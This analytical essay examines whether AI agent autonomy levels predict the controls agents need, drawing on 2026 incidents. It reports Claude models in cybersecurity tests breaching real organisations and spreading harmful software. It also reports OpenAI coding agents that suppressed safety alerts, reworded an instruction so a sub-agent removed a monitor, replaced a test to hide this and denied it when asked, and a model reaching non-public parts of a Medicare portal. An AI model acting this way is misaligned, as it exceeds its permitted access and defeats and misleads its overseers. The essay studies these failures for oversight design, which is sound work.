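A company that set controls by autonomy alone would put tighter controls on meeting reminders than on chemicals. Some agents scored high on both risk and autonomy. One group of security-related actions scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic believes that many of these were tests.

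The table shows selected extremes, so we can't infer from it how closely risk and autonomy are related in general. The risk scores are also debatable. A rating of 2.2 seems low for an agent that trades with real money, but Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed the trades.

### One product at several levels

On Feng and colleagues' scale, a Claude Code user who approves each action is roughly an approver (level 4). A user who turns on full automatic approval is closer to an observer (level 5), although they can still interrupt. The model and its tools are the same in both cases, so Claude Code's level varies from session to session. About a fifth of newer users' sessions are near level 5, compared with more than two-fifths of the most experienced users' sessions.

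The level can also change within a session. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, as a level 3 agent would, and asked for approval or confirmation in 11%, as a level 4 agent would. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly determine autonomy, which is "not a fixed property of a model or system".

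Changes in turn length fit the view of Feng and colleagues that capability does not determine autonomy. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth. If better models had caused it, turn length should have jumped on the days they were released. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

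Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the important decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session would therefore be at a low autonomy level for planning and a high one for execution, in line with Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who rated each function separately.

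The user's expertise also affects how much an agent does and how often it succeeds. A typical request from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Part of that gap exists because experts do different work. After accounting for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up a five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% from novice to expert. Novices achieved a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. A retailer that lets an agent work alone should therefore consider who will read its results, because the agent's level does not include that information.

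Neither study provides much evidence about the most independent agents. The later one excludes sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity.

Anthropic argues from the February data that it is too early to require a particular form of supervision, such as approval of every action. It would prefer rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in avoiding mandatory approvals. But the experiments on human review also suggest that requiring approval achieves little by itself.

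### Whether raters agree on a level

A level can guide controls only if different people would assign the same one. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tested for such agreement by having three researchers rate ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. The researchers read the code instead of running the agents, which is cheaper and prevents the agents from causing harm during the test. The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose would require running each agent, perhaps several times.

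The raters placed each application at a lower, middle or higher level on five attributes. Two concern impact, which combines capability and reach: which actions the agent can take, and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether the developer fixed the sequence of steps, when the agent consults a person, and what the user can see of its work. Many ratings depend on a single setting. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can have an agent ask for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never.

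The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₒ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when all the ratings agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. It was 0.67 for the sequence of steps, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for the environment, 0.47 for what users can see, and 0.30 for actions.

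The low figure for actions partly reflects how similar the applications were. In the final ratings, eight of the ten were at the higher level for actions and two were at the middle level. If the individual ratings had the same proportions, raters would agree by chance 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for human involvement gives about 84%. The raters therefore agreed on actions more often than the kappa might suggest, but only about ten percentage points more often than by chance.

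Some disagreements were substantive. Developers can add their own tools, so the framework's settings do not show everything an agent can do. A log may help a programmer find a fault but mean nothing to the user. Cihon and colleagues also could not settle whether an agent that needs approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. The write-up is inconsistent about what users can see, with no applications at the lower level in the text but five in the table.

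The test was small, with ten applications and three raters from the same project, and it did not use any of the scales with four to six levels. No one seems to have published a study of how well raters agree when applying the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, although other researchers have already based risk tiers and product ratings on them.

### Ratings of thirty products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the most extensive attempt to apply those five roles to real products. It rates 30 agents based on public documents and, where possible, hands-on use of demos, but not on tests of how the agents behaved.

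Many agents span a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent spans levels 2 to 4, and the browsing agent Perplexity Comet spans levels 4 and 5. HubSpot's Breeze, which automates business tasks, is at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs an agent and at level 5 once that agent responds to events by itself. A chat product can be at level 1 when it answers a question and at levels 3 to 5 when it does longer research.

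At least one other researcher reviewed each entry, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%). This low rate is encouraging, but it does not measure agreement on levels, because most fields record simpler facts, such as a product's price. A reviewer checking an existing entry may also accept a rating they would not have chosen, especially one as broad as "level 3 to 5".

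The ratings poorly predict which controls a product has. Feng and colleagues' definition of a level 5 agent includes an emergency off-switch, but the researchers found no documented way to stop four products that work autonomously, including Breeze. On some business platforms, customers can stop all their agents at once but can't stop just one. Comet, which has one of the highest ratings, had no documented sandbox, while Breeze works mainly on a company's internal records, which limits the harm it can do elsewhere. A buyer who knew only that both products could reach level 5 would not know which one needed tighter limits on the websites it can use.

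These findings describe products at the end of 2025, and developers may have controls they have not published. But buyers have to choose based on what developers publish.

### Tests that were not isolated

We can apply a harder test to the incidents of 2026 by asking whether a different autonomy level would have called for the measure that failed. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment of all four.

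In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake in environments built by an outside partner had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

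All the runs were at level 5 in practice. A single copy of Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without anybody approving its actions. Feng and colleagues accept level 5 in a closed environment, and Anthropic thought its environment was closed. The level therefore correctly indicated that the runs needed isolation, but the isolation did not work.

Moving the agent down to level 4 might not have helped, because a person approving its actions would also have believed that everything was simulated and might well have approved an attack on what looked like a test target. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested new automated monitors on the incidents. Those that read the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Other new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this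 behaviour.

Isolation also doesn't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless about possible harm. It has withdrawn its July description of the incidents as closer to operational failures. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. All three models had the same autonomy level, because they had the same task and lack of supervision, but a laboratory would have more reason to restrict Mythos 5.

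In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI describes two unsanctioned actions by its model GPT-5.6 Sol in the institute's tests. The agents could go online to download tools, and their instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack, but nobody had told them explicitly what else they could or could not do on the internet. The institute considers this a possible cause.

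These agents probably had as much autonomy as those in Anthropic's tests, but they needed a different measure. Cutting the connection would have defeated the purpose, so the institute needed to specify the permitted uses and block other destinations. A tester could not determine from a level of 5 which of the two measures to use.

### Instructions taken as permission

In October, OpenAI reported that two coding agents had weakened the systems it uses to detect misbehaviour by its models. Neither was trying to attack anything, according to *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026).

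In one case, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from employees' Slack comments and told it not to post anything there while searching. When the monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that this rule did not apply to automatic safety alerts, but then reversed its decision and had a sub-agent suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording problems, but no person received a warning.

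In the other case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version. The agent had an instruction never to disable the monitor, but when it passed the job to a sub-agent, it changed the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate". Both agents took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the main agent said it had not.

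The users set the tasks and received the results but apparently did not approve each change, which suggests level 4 or 5. OpenAI also requires an automatic reviewer for all internal use of its coding agent, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. These agents therefore had a monitor and a reviewer, as a cautious scheme might require at a high autonomy level, but no barrier kept them from changing the monitor. Requiring monitoring at a given level does not determine who can switch it off.

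A lower autonomy level could have made more difference here than in Anthropic's tests. If the user had approved every edit, they might have noticed that the monitor was gone. But the second agent had also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence, so a user who relied on the tests would have seen nothing wrong.

OpenAI had seen several other cases in which a monitored agent launched software with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has given its reviewer more specific instructions. It also plans to require an argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of workload, and to shut down automatically those that fall short. These measures depend on what is running, not on the autonomy of the agent that launched it.

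OpenAI has not determined why the agents acted this way. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives two possibilities: the agents followed their instructions too zealously, or they tend to avoid monitoring. Clearer instructions would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

### A statistics portal in Australia

In the Australian incident, an OpenAI model assigned to research public healthcare costs consulted a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached areas that the government says were not public. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compares OpenAI's account with the government's. OpenAI says its model accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says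 it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September. Both sides say there is no evidence that it accessed personal records.

It is unclear from public accounts how closely anyone supervised the model. The AI Agent Index rates research products at levels 3 to 5, and this one was probably in that range. At level 4, the model would have needed approval for consequential actions, but a request to download health statistics would hardly have looked consequential. On Safin and Balta's separate agency scale, a tool for reading websites is only at level 3 of 5. If Albanese is right about the files, the model was able to change an outside system, which its assigned task did not require.

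The limit on which parts of an outside system the model could use failed, and perhaps the portal's own protection did too. A retailer's agent that looks up delivery times on a courier's website would need the same kind of limit, whether or not a clerk approves its refunds.

The government was angry about the delay as well as the access. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), the model entered the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September. Moving the model to another level of user involvement would not have required anyone to notify the Australians sooner.

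### Gaps that the incidents reveal

The next table lists five gaps drawn from the incidents, using pairs of refund agents that share a level but need different measures. All the agents pay refunds without approval, which puts them at level 5 on the looser definition.

| Difference | One agent | Another agent | Extra measure for the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual connection | Its test system has no route to real payments | Its test system can reach real payments by mistake | An independent check of the connection before each run |
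| Credentials | It has one password, which works only for refunds | It can also find a manager's password | Removal of the stray password |
| Interpretation of permission | Its instructions allow refunds up to €100 and nothing else | Its instructions allow refunds "as appropriate" | Explicit limits that the payment system enforces |
| Sub-agents | It works alone | It passes work to other agents | The same limits and monitoring for every agent it uses |
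| Speed of detection | An alert stops it within a minute | Someone reads its log every three months | Automatic alerts, and a lower spending cap until they work |

Credentials are a particular problem because an agent can acquire them while it works. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had obtained login details from one of the systems that installed its software and used them to enter a security company's database. A list of the passwords the agent had at the start of the run would have understated what it could access.

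Interpretation can also get worse during a run. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long stretches of work, and trained them to do better. In Anthropic's usage data, a 45-minute turn was exceptionally long, but the runs in its test incidents lasted about 13 to 45 times as long. The usage study therefore provides little evidence about the conditions in which the models in those incidents failed.

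Sub-agents make it hard even to assign a level. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the main agent is its sub-agent's user, so the sub-agent could be at level 1 while the main agent is at level 5. Reading the code can reveal some of these differences within a system. In two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues rated, one sub-agent consults a person, but the sub-agents that carry out the work do not.

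The longer a failure goes undetected, the more harm it can do. If a fraudster took the refund agent's full daily limit of €2,000 for 84 days, the time that passed before OpenAI notified Australia, the retailer would lose €168,000. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, but the company did not identify the relevant records until August. Sometimes outsiders notice first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

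### Bad categories or badly applied controls

A defender of autonomy levels could blame these failures on poor containment rather than on the levels, and so see no need for a better scale. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. McKerchar makes a similar argument in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos. After an OpenAI test agent broke out of its sandbox and entered Hugging Face's systems, McKerchar saw mainly a failure of containment, which long-established security practices could address, and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure.

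METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives this argument some support. METR scores incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to deceive people, not by the agent's autonomy level. It reports that none of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if people had used it. OpenAI's October cases are closer to exceptions, since one agent stopped the alerts and the other removed a monitor.

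The argument is convincing for Anthropic's isolated tests, where the level already implied the measure that failed. It is weaker for the Australian portal, because no level of user involvement determines which parts of a website a model may use. Better engineering could have prevented that incident too, but the engineers would have had to examine what the model could access, which they would not have learned to do from its autonomy level.

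The incidents also cannot show how well levels predict failure, because there is little to compare them with. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or roughly one in 23,500, made up the three incidents disclosed in July. The other runs were probably about as autonomous, so their level would not distinguish them from the six that caused harm. To find out whether autonomy raises the risk, a laboratory would have to give the same model the same tasks and access at several levels and compare the failure rates. It would need a very large number of runs, because at a rate of one failure in 23,500, 100,000 runs at each level would produce only about four failures per level.
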